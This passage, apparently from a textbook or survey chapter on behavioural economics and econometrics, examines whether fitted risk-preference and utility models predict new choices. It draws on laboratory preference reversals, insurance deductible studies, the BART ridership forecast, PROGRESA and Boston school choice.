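Dividing the second line by the first leaves p(1 − p). In the first experiment this is 0.0258/0.088, or about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot be larger than 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no combination of error rates fits the data. The other two experiments also give values above 0.25, though the value in the second is only 0.27 and the third had only 14 subjects. Random error of this simple sort would make choices and prices disagree often, but it does not explain why they disagree so much more often in one direction than the other.

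Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price bets differently from how they choose between them. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually not far enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, the ratio of the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with the number of students who priced the long shot higher, but at −0.03 with the number who chose the safer bet. Possible losses affected choices strongly and prices hardly at all.

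The selling prices also misrepresent the students' taste for risk. In the first experiment they asked on average $3.56 more for the long shots than the bets would pay, so a curve fitted to these prices would describe people who love to gamble. Yet the same students turned down the long shot about half the time.

Economists at first doubted that preference reversals mattered to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) report experiments they designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, with controls for weak incentives and confusion about the procedure. Collins and James (2015) recount that the reversals persisted despite these controls. In *An Extended Replication in Las Vegas*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that casino patrons also made them, including with bets that lose money on average.

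Later work has reduced the effect, but it remains a problem for forecasters. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied repetition, feedback and markets, and reduced the frequency of reversals. Collins and James attribute reversals to a combination of the form of the question and random choice, which is more plausible than either alone because the simple error model fails. If they are right, a forecaster can keep a single utility function but also needs to know how people answer each type of question. Errors in that part of the model can look like errors in the utility function, as with the choice rules that Wilcox compared.

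### Several measures of one person's risk aversion

Preference reversal is about how a person ranks two bets. Researchers can also test whether a person's risk aversion parameter carries over between tasks by estimating it in each task and comparing the estimates.

One common method is the pricing task from Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, which economists call the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The subject owns a bet and names the lowest price she would accept for it. The experimenter then draws a random counteroffer. If the counteroffer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for that amount. Otherwise, she plays the bet. She has no reason to exaggerate her price. For example, if the bet is worth $3 to her and she asks for $4, she keeps the bet at a counteroffer of $3.50, even though she would rather have the money.

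Another method uses a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. A higher bid makes her more likely to win but leaves her less profit if she does. In the usual model, with n bidders who share the power function and whose values for the prize are spread evenly upward from zero, each should bid

(n − 1)/(n − η) × her value.

In an auction with four bidders, a risk-neutral bidder who values the prize at $10 offers $7.50. A bidder with η = 0.5 offers $8.57, accepting a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. The same η implies that she would accept $2.50 for a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing. If she asks for $6 instead, her η in the pricing task is about −0.36, and she appears to enjoy risk.

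Isaac and James compared these two methods in 2000. According to Friedman and Sunder, they found a strong negative correlation between the same people's estimates. Those who looked most averse to risk in the auction tended to look least averse when they named prices. Each set of estimates agreed with earlier studies of the same method. Adding a constant to one measure cannot reconcile them, and neither can any rescaling that preserves the order of the subjects. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe remarked that "there simply might not be such things as (risk) preferences" after finding a similar conflict in 2005.

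That conclusion depends on auction bids measuring attitudes to risk, which is doubtful. People bid more than a risk-neutral bidder would, as risk aversion predicts, but Ockenfels and Selten showed in 2005 that a simple process of adjusting to past results can produce the same high bids. Auctions in which the winner pays the third-highest bid are a sharper test, because risk aversion should lower bids in them. Kagel and Levin found in 1993 that bids in these auctions were below the risk-neutral level with five bidders, which fits risk aversion, but above it with ten, which would require the subjects to like risk. Friedman and Sunder count the auction results as evidence against utility curves. One could also read the results as a reason to stop estimating utility curves from auctions.

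Other results are harder to explain away. Kachelmeier and Shehata found in 1992 that people seemed to like risk when selling a gamble and dislike it when buying the same gamble. In an experiment with 178 students in South Carolina, measured risk aversion depended on whether the high stakes came before or after the low ones. The order mattered far more than the students' sex, age, ethnicity or major. In another experiment, the estimates moved towards risk neutrality when the experimenters displayed each lottery's average payout, which the subjects could have worked out themselves.

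In a much larger, later comparison, *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) had about 1,500 adults complete six behavioural measures of risk taking. The measures gave inconsistent results for how much risk a person would take and how people ranked against one another. The parameters of cumulative prospect theory were also inconsistent across measures. This was partly because people used different strategies in different tasks, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had suspected of choosing and pricing. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their preferences when asked for them.

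In an early study of over 100 subjects, Harlow and Brown (1990) compared risk aversion estimated from auction bids with two personality questionnaires and the level of a blood enzyme known to correlate with the questionnaire scores. The correlations were weak but significant for men, and there was no relation for women. The result for men is weaker evidence than it seems, because two other parameters of the bidding model, which in theory have nothing to do with risk, had correlations of about the same significance.

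Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave a similarly large group 39 measures, including questionnaires, paid laboratory tasks and reports of how often people did risky things such as smoking. The questionnaires correlated only weakly with the paid tasks, but they agreed with each other well enough to yield a general factor. This factor was stable over six months and related to the risky activities people reported, although people who describe themselves as cautious in a questionnaire may also describe their own activities cautiously. So people do seem to differ in a lasting way in their willingness to take risks, and questionnaires measure this better than small bets do. But a questionnaire score is not much help to someone who wants a utility function, because it doesn't give the price a person will accept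 for a coin toss.

### Friedman and Sunder's case against the curves

In the synopsis of their book, Friedman and Sunder conclude more broadly from this record that fitted curves have poor to nonexistent power to predict new choices, and they have "seen no convincing victories over naïve alternatives". They compare the curves to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from burning things. The phlogiston theory was intuitive and explained several facts, but its defenders patched it whenever it failed, for example by giving phlogiston a negative weight in some metals.

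Their most telling examples test whether risk aversion measured in an experimental game predicts real decisions. Around 1980, Binswanger asked more than 100 male farmers in India to choose among eight even-chance bets. The safest gave 50 points whatever happened, and the riskiest gave 200 points or nothing. He estimated each farmer's risk aversion and found that wealth, schooling, age and caste had no significant effect on it. Luck in the game did have an effect, perhaps because farmers who won early bets became bolder. His main aim was to explain whether farmers adopted the new techniques of the "green revolution", but the estimates had no predictive power for this. Sillers used similar games with rice farmers in the Philippines and could not relate the farmers' risk aversion to the amount of fertilizer they used.

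These studies are weaker evidence than they appear. A farmer's use of fertilizer also depends on credit, water, his neighbours' results and the weather he expects, and a utility function for money covers none of this. Sillers wrote that his own attempt "failed to produce a satisfactory test", so it does not show that the theory failed. Friedman and Sunder also acknowledge that researchers had only recently begun to treat prediction outside the sample as the crucial standard. An experiment in Denmark, for example, found considerable risk aversion over large lotteries, but the report includes no attempt to predict anything from it. For much of the sixty years, then, evidence is missing because few researchers tested predictions outside the sample.

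Friedman and Sunder's own proposal has the same gap. They suggest that economists should assume people maximize average payouts, and should explain apparent caution by the constraints people face. A householder who would miss mortgage payments after a fire has a good reason to insure, whatever the shape of her utility curve. This is sensible and predicts observable things, but in the 2011 paper they offer it as a series of examples and say they have no full theory yet.

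### How noise hides a stable preference

Two measures of the same thing can also have a low correlation because both are noisy. Suppose that true risk aversion has a variance of 1 across people in each of two tasks, and that the correlation between the tasks is 0.8. The researcher observes each person's risk aversion in each task with an independent error whose variance is also 1.

1. The errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, so they add nothing to the covariance between the two measures. It remains 0.8.
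2. They do add to the spread. Each measure now has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and a standard deviation of √2.
3. The observed correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, 0.8/(√2 × √2) = 0.4.

A strong relation therefore looks weak. In general, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of each measure's variance that reflect real differences between people. Here both shares are one half, so the observed correlation is half the true one. A researcher can estimate R for a task by giving it to the same people twice, because the correlation between the two attempts equals R if the errors are independent.

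Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, built on this idea with repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. They collected more than one version of each measure and used the duplicates to correct statistically for measurement noise. The corrected correlations between different measures of risk aversion were substantially higher than the raw ones. They warn that researchers who ignore this noise may mistake poor measurements of known phenomena for new phenomena.

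Stahl (2017), in *Assessing the Forecast Performance of Models of Choice*, shows how noisy the choices in a respectable experiment can be. He used data from the 80 people in Hey and Orme's experiment, which Wilcox had also studied. He fitted each person's parameters to their first 50 choices and used them to predict the next 50, comparing expected utility with several versions of rank-dependent utility. In the fitted half, the most flexible version gave the choices people made an average probability of about 0.71, against 0.67 for expected utility (geometric averages, calculated from the total log likelihoods). In the second half, its average fell to 0.62, while that of expected utility was 0.65.

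For just over half of the people, Stahl could also reject the hypothesis that the expected-utility parameters fitted to the first half of their choices had produced the second half. But his forecasts, like Wilcox's, were similarly poor for simulated people whose parameters never changed. He estimates that rank-dependent utility is worth using only when a forecaster has 200 or more choices from a person, and that the forecaster should otherwise use expected utility. Even choosing between the models based on sample size requires at least 100 choices. Many comparisons of elicitation methods use far fewer. In one popular method, the subject chooses one lottery from each pair in a list of ten, and the researcher infers her risk aversion from the row at which she switches.

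The noise is large enough to account for many weak correlations, but not for everything that Friedman and Sunder cite. Independent errors pull a correlation towards zero but never past it, because they multiply it by √(R₁R₂), which is not negative. If Isaac and James's strong negative correlation is not an accident of sampling, the two tasks must measure different things, or their errors must be related. The one-sided pattern of preference reversals is similarly hard to explain by independent errors.

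A high corrected correlation also does not guarantee accurate predictions. If everyone's η is exactly 0.5 higher in one task than in another, the correlation is perfect, but parameters carried over unchanged will give wrong predictions for everyone. A forecaster can add 0.5 to correct for this, but she needs data from the new task to learn the size of the difference, so she is no longer predicting from the old task alone.

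She also cannot apply the correction for noise to an individual. It describes how the true values are related across a group, but she has only the noisy answers for any one person. In the example above, an answer in task 1 explains 16% of the variation in answers to task 2, however high the true correlation is. Averaging four answers in each task would raise the observed correlation from 0.4 to 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. The practical remedy is therefore to ask each person more questions, although this is tedious.

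### Reconciling a person's answers

Decision analysts also infer utility functions, for example when they help a patient choose a treatment. Unlike the experimenter, an analyst can show the patient two answers that conflict and ask him about the conflict. Analysts therefore ask about the same utility in several ways and try to resolve the differences with the person before they calculate anything.

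They have good reason to resolve the conflict. Suppose a woman values the safer bet in Lichtenstein and Slovic's pair at $3.80 and the long shot at $7, but prefers the safer bet. If she trades at her own valuations, she will buy the long shot for $7, exchange it for the safer bet, and sell that for $3.80. She is then $3.20 poorer and has no bet. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes introduced such arguments, known as money pumps, into decision theory in 1955.

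Two standard methods of measuring utility produce another kind of conflict. In the certainty-equivalence method, the analyst asks what sure sum would be as good as a given lottery. In the probability-equivalence method, she fixes the sure sum and asks what chance of winning would make the lottery equally good. Suppose a person values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. If the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of $10 is 1, his utility for $3 is 0.5. The analyst then asks what chance of $10 would be as good as $3 for sure. To be consistent he should say 50%, but people often give a higher number. If he says 70%, his utility for $3 is 0.7.

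Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed correcting such answers for known biases. They assume that expected utility is the right guide to what people should do, and that prospect theory better describes how people answer questions. They take the size of each bias from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, in which people treat a 50% chance of a gain as if it were about 42% and weigh losses 2.25 times as much as gains.

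For the first question, the correction replaces 0.5 with 0.42. (The resemblance to the η of 0.42 found earlier for the same answer is a coincidence.) The second question is more complicated, because a man who imagines having $3 for sure sees the lottery as a chance to gain $7 or lose $3. On Tversky and Kahneman's estimates he treats the 70% chance of a gain as about 0.53 and the 30% chance of a loss as about 0.33. He is indifferent when

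0.53 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.33 × u, hence u = 0.53/(0.53 + 0.74) ≈ 0.42.

The corrections turn the answers of 0.5 and 0.7 into the same number. In their experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that these corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods. They took the sizes of the biases from other data, so the agreement is evidence for the correction.

This still does not prove that the corrected number is right. Suppose this man takes probabilities at face value and only gives extra weight to losses. His first answer then needs no correction, and his utility for $3 is 0.5. His second answer gives 0.7/(0.7 + 2.25 × 0.3), or 0.51. These two values agree almost as well as the corrected ones, but they lead to different advice. If he can have $3 for sure or a 45% chance of $10, an analyst who uses 0.42 will recommend the lottery, and one who uses 0.5 will recommend the $3.

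Whether 0.42 is his own utility is therefore open to dispute. One objection is that the bias estimates are typical values from one group of subjects. If he distorts probabilities less than they did, the analyst will correct his utilities for a mistake he never made. A deeper objection is that giving extra weight to losses may not be a mistake. If he would feel the loss of $3 more keenly than a gain of the same size, and knows it, then an analyst who removes that extra weight replaces his concern with hers. No pattern of choices will settle this, because it is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise about separating what people want from how they go wrong.

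But using the answers uncorrected isn't neutral either. An analyst who takes 0.5 or 0.7 directly from his answers has to assume that he obeyed expected utility when he gave them, and he can't have done so both times. She must pick one of the two numbers, average them or correct them, and each option relies on some view about which answer went wrong. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their correction when an interactive session with the person isn't possible. On that view, the corrected utility is a guess at what he would say after thinking it over, and his actual considered answer would take precedence.

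Asking him to be careful is not enough to get that answer. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, which used real money, the experimenter reminded each student of his earlier choices, urged him to change his mind if he wished, and later did the same with his prices. The students still priced the long shot higher in more than half of the cases in which they had chosen the safer bet. However, the reminders only let them compare choices with earlier choices and prices with earlier prices. To show a person the contradiction, an analyst would put his choice and the two prices side by side.

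Once he has seen the conflict in such a session, he may change whichever answer is easier to change, or the one he thinks the analyst disapproves of. Because the session requires his answers to agree by the end, their agreement is no longer evidence about the utility function. The analyst can get such evidence by coming back another day with a question they did not discuss, such as the choice between $3 and the 45% chance of $10, and writing down her prediction before he answers.

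## Insurance choices and forecasts of policy changes

A decision analyst can test a model by asking the same person another question, but researchers who study real purchases can't. They can use insurers' and employers' records of people who have already made several comparable choices. They can also use changes, such as new railways, school subsidies and admission rules, that gave people new options after researchers had fitted a model to choices among the old ones.

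### Limits on a household's risk aversion

Households pay a higher premium for a lower deductible, so the deductible a household picks implies a range for its risk aversion. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, used these ranges to test whether each household's auto and home deductibles fit a single level of risk aversion. They assumed that households maximize expected utility, that claims arrive at random at a rate specific to each household and type of coverage, and that households know these rates.

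A simplified example with invented prices, in which a household makes at most one claim a year, shows how the limits arise. With the exponential utility function, a household with risk aversion r and a probability p of making a claim will pay, for a deductible of d instead of a larger one of D, up to

(1/r) · ln[ (1 − p + p·e^(rD)) / (1 − p + p·e^(rd)) ].

Suppose a household has a 10% chance of an auto claim and chooses a $250 deductible. Lowering the deductible from $500 to $250 adds $35 to the premium and saves $25 on average. Lowering it further, to $100, would add another $30 to the premium and save another $15 on average.

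1. It accepted the first cut, so r is at least about 0.0010.
2. It declined the second, so r is at most about 0.0046.

The same household has a 5% chance of a home claim and pays $65 to cut its home deductible from $500 to $250, which implies an r of at least about 0.0050. The two ranges don't overlap, so no single r accounts for both choices.

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum rejected the hypothesis that households' risk preferences are stable across types of insurance, and the result held under several changes to their assumptions. Many households appeared more risk averse when choosing home insurance than when choosing auto insurance.

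A larger sample from an American insurer shows roughly how often one value of r is enough. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, studied 4,170 households that had each chosen three deductibles, for auto collision, other auto damage and the home. For 541 households, no single r could explain all three choices, even if the household could distort each probability in any way. Expected utility with the true claim rates could explain the choices of two in five of the other 3,629, or roughly a third of the whole sample.

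The limits depend on what the household believes. If the household in the example thinks its chance of a home claim is 10% instead of 5%, the $65 requires an r of only about 0.0030, which is within the range from its auto policy. Its attitude to risk would then be stable, and the conflict would come from the analyst's assumption about its beliefs.

Barseghyan and colleagues found in the 2016 paper that allowing for such distortions greatly helps to explain households' choices. Four in five of the 3,629 households made choices consistent with a straight-line utility function and distorted probabilities, where the only restriction was that a larger true probability always got a larger distorted one. The choices of nearly half of the households could not be explained without distortions of this kind, while fewer than one in 20 households required a curved utility function. On average, the inferred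 distortions greatly exaggerated small probabilities.

That is good evidence against the simple model, but it doesn't show that the richer one would predict a fourth choice. Barseghyan and colleagues assume that a household's parameters are stable across coverages and use that assumption to narrow them down, so they can't also test it. A model that lets every household distort probabilities in its own way is also very flexible. To account for this flexibility, they used an index that gives a model less credit for choices it could hardly have failed to match, and the distortion model still scored much higher. The single distortion function that best described everybody explained all three choices for nearly one in five of the households whose choices fit an increasing distortion function. To test whether a household's parameters carry over, a researcher would have to fit them to its choices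 in two of the coverages and predict its choice in the third.

### Who is more cautious, and how cautious

*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) uses a less demanding test, which is whether people who take less risk than their colleagues in one choice also do so in others, whatever the absolute level of their risk aversion. The study covers 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an American aluminium producer. For 2004 the company offered these employees new benefits, so most of them could not keep their old health, drug and dental plans. Each employee chose coverage for five kinds of insurance: health, prescription drugs, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability. They also decided how much of their retirement contributions to put into the two safest of 13 funds.

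Einav and colleagues compared ranks because computing a level of risk aversion from each choice would have required them to specify what employees expected to claim, how claims arise, whether insured people spend more on care, and the shape of the utility function. These assumptions differ between dental bills and disability, and a mistake about one coverage could look like an unstable preference. Ranks are less sensitive to such mistakes. If all employees underestimate their risk of disability by the same proportion, they all look less cautious in that choice, but the most cautious employee still looks the most cautious. The researchers could order the options within each coverage without a model because the options differed almost entirely in how much financial risk the employee kept.

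The table gives the rank correlations between the six choices.

| | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.40 | | | | |
| Dental | 0.24 | 0.28 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.59 | |
| Retirement funds | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

All 15 correlations are positive. Those among the insurance choices average about 0.27 and are highest between similar kinds of insurance. Retirement investment choices are almost uncorrelated with the rest.

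Sick people might buy more of every kind of cover, which would produce correlations even without a common attitude to risk. Einav and colleagues therefore controlled for each employee's expected claims and the claims they later made. In the model they used for this, the average of all 15 correlations fell only from 0.26 to 0.23, though the link between retirement funds and disability cover disappeared.

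Correlations between such choices can be low even when preferences are perfectly stable. Suppose 100 employees rank in the same order, from most to least cautious, for two types of coverage. In the first, the safe option is so cheap that everyone except the least cautious employee takes it. In the second, it is so expensive that only the most cautious employee does. A single ranking explains all 200 choices, but the correlation between the two coverages is about 0.01. Noise in the choices lowers correlations further, as it does in laboratory measures.

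Because a correlation of 1 is the wrong benchmark, Einav and colleagues used two others. The first was how much personal characteristics explained. An employee's other choices explained 22.7% of the variation in health cover, while age, sex, pay and other personal characteristics together explained 3.7%. For every kind of insurance, the other choices explained at least four times as much as these characteristics did. For retirement funds, however, the other choices explained only 0.4% and the characteristics 4.3%. The second benchmark was the correlation between an employee's new health insurance choice and the same employee's choice a year earlier, under the old set of plans. It was only about 0.20, and by that standard the correlations between different kinds of insurance are respectable.

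These results may still overstate how much of the common element is an attitude to risk. The employees chose all five kinds of insurance in the same few weeks, on the same worksheet, and 26% of them took the safest option every time. Someone who always ticks the option with the most cover, without thinking about the odds, would also appear consistently risk averse. Einav and colleagues nevertheless regard the common format as an advantage, because it removes differences between the choices that have nothing to do with risk. Employees arranged their retirement investment separately, so this habit would not affect it, and it is the only choice that the others barely predict. But it also differs in other respects. For example, age matters more because people invest for retirement over decades. The correlation between health and drug cover also depends partly on the 17% of employees who took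 the cheapest health plan, which is harder to rank because it came with a savings account. Excluding them reduces the correlation from 0.55 to 0.32 in the same statistical model.

Employees' choices of health cover and retirement funds were slightly more correlated among those who seemed more attentive to their finances. The correlation was 0.08 for employees who had adjusted their retirement portfolio during the year and 0.05 for the others. It was 0.08 for the highest-paid employees and 0.03 for the lowest-paid. The more attentive employees may have made fewer mistakes, which could explain the difference, but a correlation of 0.08 is still of little use for forecasting.

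### The share who were consistent in all six choices

Einav and colleagues then asked how many employees made choices that one level of risk aversion could explain. As in the deductible example, each choice gives a range, and an employee is consistent if all six ranges overlap. To keep the comparison about ranks, they let the costs that an option leaves to the employee count for more or less in each kind of choice. In the model, the value of option j is

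E[u(w − λ·c_j − p_j)],

where w is the employee's wealth or income, p_j is the premium and c_j is the cost that the employee would have to pay under that option. The factor λ is the same for all employees but may differ between kinds of choice. A λ of 1 means that employees expect the right costs, and a lower value means that they expect too little or play the costs down for some other reason.

With the values of λ that make the most employees consistent, just over 30% were consistent across all six choices and 38% across the five insurance choices. These upper limits include employees who would count as consistent anyway because they always took the safest option, which fits any sufficiently high level of risk aversion. These employees make up 5% of the sample for all six choices and 26% for the insurance choices, so the model accounts for only another 12% of employees in insurance.

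Einav and colleagues tested levels by setting every λ to 1. The share for all six choices then fell to 5% according to their text and 8% according to their table. Freeing only the λ for retirement funds raised it to 28%, almost as high as with all six free. Most of the conflict between levels was therefore between how employees treated investments and how they treated insurance.

The fitted values of λ are hard to interpret as beliefs. For health, drug and disability insurance they are between 0.42 and 0.55, as if employees expected about half of the true costs, whereas the households with auto and home policies seemed to exaggerate small risks. But λ also reflects wording, planning horizons and anything else that shifts everyone's choices in the same direction, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

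### How both results can be true

In insurance, as in the laboratory, everyone's risk aversion can shift from one task to another without changing their ranking. The 2011 study tested whether levels of risk aversion are the same across choices, and the 2012 study measured how well ranks carry over, so rejecting equal levels in the first is compatible with finding a common component in the second. Alcoa's employees show both results in a single data set, because far more of them were consistent once the general level could differ between choices. The insurer's customers also show both results. In the 2016 paper, their deductibles had positive rank correlations across the three coverages, and these correlations came from the households whose choices fit stable preferences with distorted probabilities.

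An insurer that knows only its customers' auto deductibles can make a reasonable guess about which of them will want more home cover, but it can't tell how many will buy at a given price, because the auto data don't show how cautious customers generally are about their homes. To estimate that, it needs at least some home policies from the same population. Einav and colleagues suggest that economists who borrow a risk-aversion estimate for a new model should consider taking it from a similar kind of decision. Many in their field, themselves included, had used consensus figures from the wider literature.

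*Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) also found limits to rank stability. It compared households' deductibles in three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose in two kinds of liability insurance, where far more money is at stake. Households kept their rank between choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not when the magnitudes were very different. This result appeared robust to differences in wealth and access to credit, which could matter because a household without savings might fear even a small loss.

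In *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, Collier, Schwartz and colleagues estimated households' risk aversion from their flood insurance deductibles, which involve small stakes, and from their coverage limits, which involve large ones. In standard models, the median risk aversion estimate (η) was 108 for the deductibles and at least 112 for the limits. These medians are similar, but they do not show that households kept their rank in risk aversion, because the households that were more cautious in one choice may not have been the more cautious ones in the other.

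An η of 108 is also implausibly high as a general attitude to risk. With the power function applied to total wealth, utility is proportional to −w^(−107), which approaches zero from below as w grows. Losing 1% of wealth multiplies this negative number by 0.99^(−107), or about 2.9, so the household would refuse any fair coin toss that might cost it 1% of its wealth, however large the possible gain. Rabin's theorem led critics of expected utility to expect such absurdities when a curve fitted to small stakes is applied to large ones. Here the curve for large stakes was just as extreme, because households tended to insure fully at premiums well above the average loss. Collier and colleagues find that distorted probabilities explain both decisions for most of the households.

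### Forecasting the riders of a new railway

Two insurance policies that someone already owns provide a fairly easy test of a preference model, but planners usually want to know what people will do when their options change. The economist Daniel McFadden had a chance to test such a forecast in the early 1970s, when the San Francisco area was opening a new rail system, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART).

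McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972, before BART was available to them, and fitted a model to how they got to work. The model gave each way of travelling a utility that depended mainly on its cost and on the time spent riding, walking and waiting. It then used the logistic choice rule extended to several options:

P(i) = e^(V_i) / (e^(V_1) + e^(V_2) + … ).

Nobody in the survey had travelled to work by BART, so the team had no past BART trips to extrapolate from. They could describe the new trains only by attributes the model already had weights for, such as travel time and cost. This works if commuters care about those attributes in much the same way on a train as in a bus or car.

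Applied to 631 commuters after BART had opened, the model gave the following shares, in per cent.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Car pool | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The official forecast for BART was 15%. In his Nobel lecture, McFadden said his team was lucky to come so close, given the standard errors of their forecasts. The model's other errors, of up to four percentage points, are probably a fairer guide to its accuracy.

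A planner deciding how many trains to run needs only the total number of riders, but the model also had some success predicting individual choices. On average, it assigned the 39 people who took BART a 29% chance of doing so, and everyone else a chance of about 5%. That is far better than assigning 6% to everybody, though the model still predicted that most of the actual riders would travel another way.

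The choice rule may have contributed to the errors. Under the logistic rule, a new option takes the same proportion of every existing option's probability. If someone has a 60% chance of driving alone, 20% of joining a car pool and 20% of taking the bus, and BART gets 10%, the others fall to 54%, 18% and 18%. But a train is a closer substitute for a bus than for a car, so BART should draw a larger proportion of bus riders than of drivers. The model predicted too many bus riders and too few lone drivers, which fits this explanation, although wrong values for time or cost could have had the same effect.

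Kenneth Train describes a much larger error in his textbook on discrete choice. The forecasters originally treated walking to a BART station as a separate way of travelling, and their model predicted twelve times as many people commuting this way as actually did. They traced the error mainly to the neighbourhoods around the stations, where walking was a different experience from walking to a bus stop. The model used a single value for a minute's walk, and that value did not hold for walks to the stations. In Train's version of the comparison, the BART figures cover people who reached it by bus or car, so the famous match between 6.3% and 6.2% excludes the failed forecast for people who walked.

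### School subsidies in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began to pay poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The programme, PROGRESA, started only in villages chosen by lottery, so researchers could measure its effect by comparing them with the other villages. In a 2006 study, the economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used the experiment to test a model of family decisions. They fitted the model without any data on families who were receiving the subsidy, predicted what the subsidy would do, and compared the predictions with the measured effects.

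Todd and Wolpin used differences in children's wages among unsubsidized families to predict the effect of a subsidy for school attendance. A child who goes to school gives up wages, so where children can earn more, school costs the family more and fewer children should attend. The subsidy reduces this cost. If a child could earn 100 pesos a week and the subsidy is 40, the family faces the same gap between work and school as an unsubsidized family whose child could earn 60. The subsidized family also has more money if the child attends, so the model has to allow for the effect of income as well.

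In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each of their children will study, work or stay at home, taking into account how each decision affects later ones. The model's predictions broadly matched the experimental effects on school attendance. Even a perfect model would not match them exactly, because the effects were measured on a limited number of families and so contain some error. A gap between the predicted and measured effects counts against the model only if it is larger than this error would produce.

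Todd and Wolpin then used the model to forecast effects that the experiment could not measure. They predicted that children who had the subsidy throughout their school years would complete about half a year more schooling. They also found a payment schedule that, according to the model, would add more schooling at a similar cost. It moved money from the lower grades, where nearly all children attended anyway, to the higher ones. The successful test makes these forecasts more credible, but it covered short-term attendance under one schedule, while the forecasts extend to completed schooling and a different schedule.

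### School choice in Boston

A forecast can fail even when the model of choice works, as happened in Boston. The city had divided its schools into three large zones, and families ranked the schools open to them. In 2013 it considered several plans that would change which schools each family could apply to. At the city's request, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi estimated models of how parents rank schools and forecast what each plan would do. After the city adopted a new plan, they published updated forecasts before families chose schools under it. They specified the outcomes on which the forecasts would be judged, including how far children would travel, which schools they could get into and how many would be left without a place.

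Once the outcomes were known, Pathak and Shi found that in one of the two grades they examined, a simple ad hoc rule had done as well as their elaborate models. They then reran the same fitted models with the actual applicants instead of the forecast ones. The models now predicted both parents' rankings and the outcomes that mattered to the city better than the simple rule did. Most of the inconsistency had come from wrong forecasts of who would apply, which the choice models took as an input.

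A small error in the input can have a large effect on such outcomes. If a grade has 2,000 places, and the district expects 2,100 applicants but gets 2,300, at least 300 children will go without a place instead of 100, even if the model predicts every family's ranking perfectly.

Pathak and Shi also refitted the models to the choices parents made under the new plan, which did not significantly improve the predictions. The measure Andrews and colleagues call transfer deterioration was therefore close to 1. Low deterioration alone is weak evidence for a model, but these models had also predicted better than a rival once they were given the right applicants. Together, the two results are good evidence that what the models captured about parents' preferences did not depend on the old zones. However, the new plan changed less for these parents than BART did for commuters, because the families still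 lived in the same city and ranked many of the same schools.

### Whether to hold back the unusual group

Lotteries and abrupt reforms are rare, so Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin proposed in 2007 that researchers could imitate them by leaving a deliberately unusual group out of the fit. They modelled how American women decide about work, school, marriage, children and welfare, and fitted the model to women in five states. They then tested it on women in Texas, where welfare benefits were much lower. This tested the model's predictions under a policy it had not been fitted to, which are the kind a government needs when it considers cutting benefits. Ordinary cross-validation, such as leaving out a random tenth of the women, would not have done this because both groups would have had the same range of benefits.

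The drawback of holding out the unusual group is that it often contains the most useful data. If benefits vary little among the other states, researchers can learn little from those states about how women respond to benefits, and their estimates will be imprecise. As Wilcox found with lotteries, imprecise estimates can spoil predictions even when the model is right. So a poor prediction for Texas might only mean that the researchers had left out the data they needed to estimate the model.

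Bayesian statisticians have a more general objection. They compare models by the probability each one gave to all the data, having averaged over its possible parameters. Call the data used for fitting y₁ and the data held back y₂. For a model M,

p(y₁, y₂ | M) = p(y₁ | M) · p(y₂ | y₁, M).

The second factor is the model's score on the held-back group after it has learned from the rest. Judging models by this factor alone ignores the first. Suppose model a has log probabilities of −100 for y₁ and −60 for y₂, and model b has −112 and −57. Model b scores 3 higher on the held-back group, but model a scores 9 higher on all the data. Someone who considered both models equally plausible at the start should now strongly prefer a.

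The calculation assumes that the researchers wrote down their models before looking at y₁, which they seldom do. A researcher who finds that a model fits badly will change it, perhaps by adding a term for a pattern she has noticed, and the first factor then reflects her revisions as well as the model's merits. In 2012, Frank Schorfheide and Wolpin agreed that a Bayesian who could trust the modellers should use all the data, but showed why a policymaker who suspects the modellers of tailoring their models to the data might want to withhold some of it. On this view, the case for holding back Texas depends more on how the researchers work than on statistics.

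A researcher can get some of both advantages by testing the model on the unusual group first, then refitting it to everybody before making a real forecast. The final estimates are untested, but they come from a kind of model that has passed the test once. This procedure does not help her decide what to do if the model fails. If she revises it until it predicts behavior in Texas, she has in effect used Texas to fit it, and she needs another unusual group to test it.

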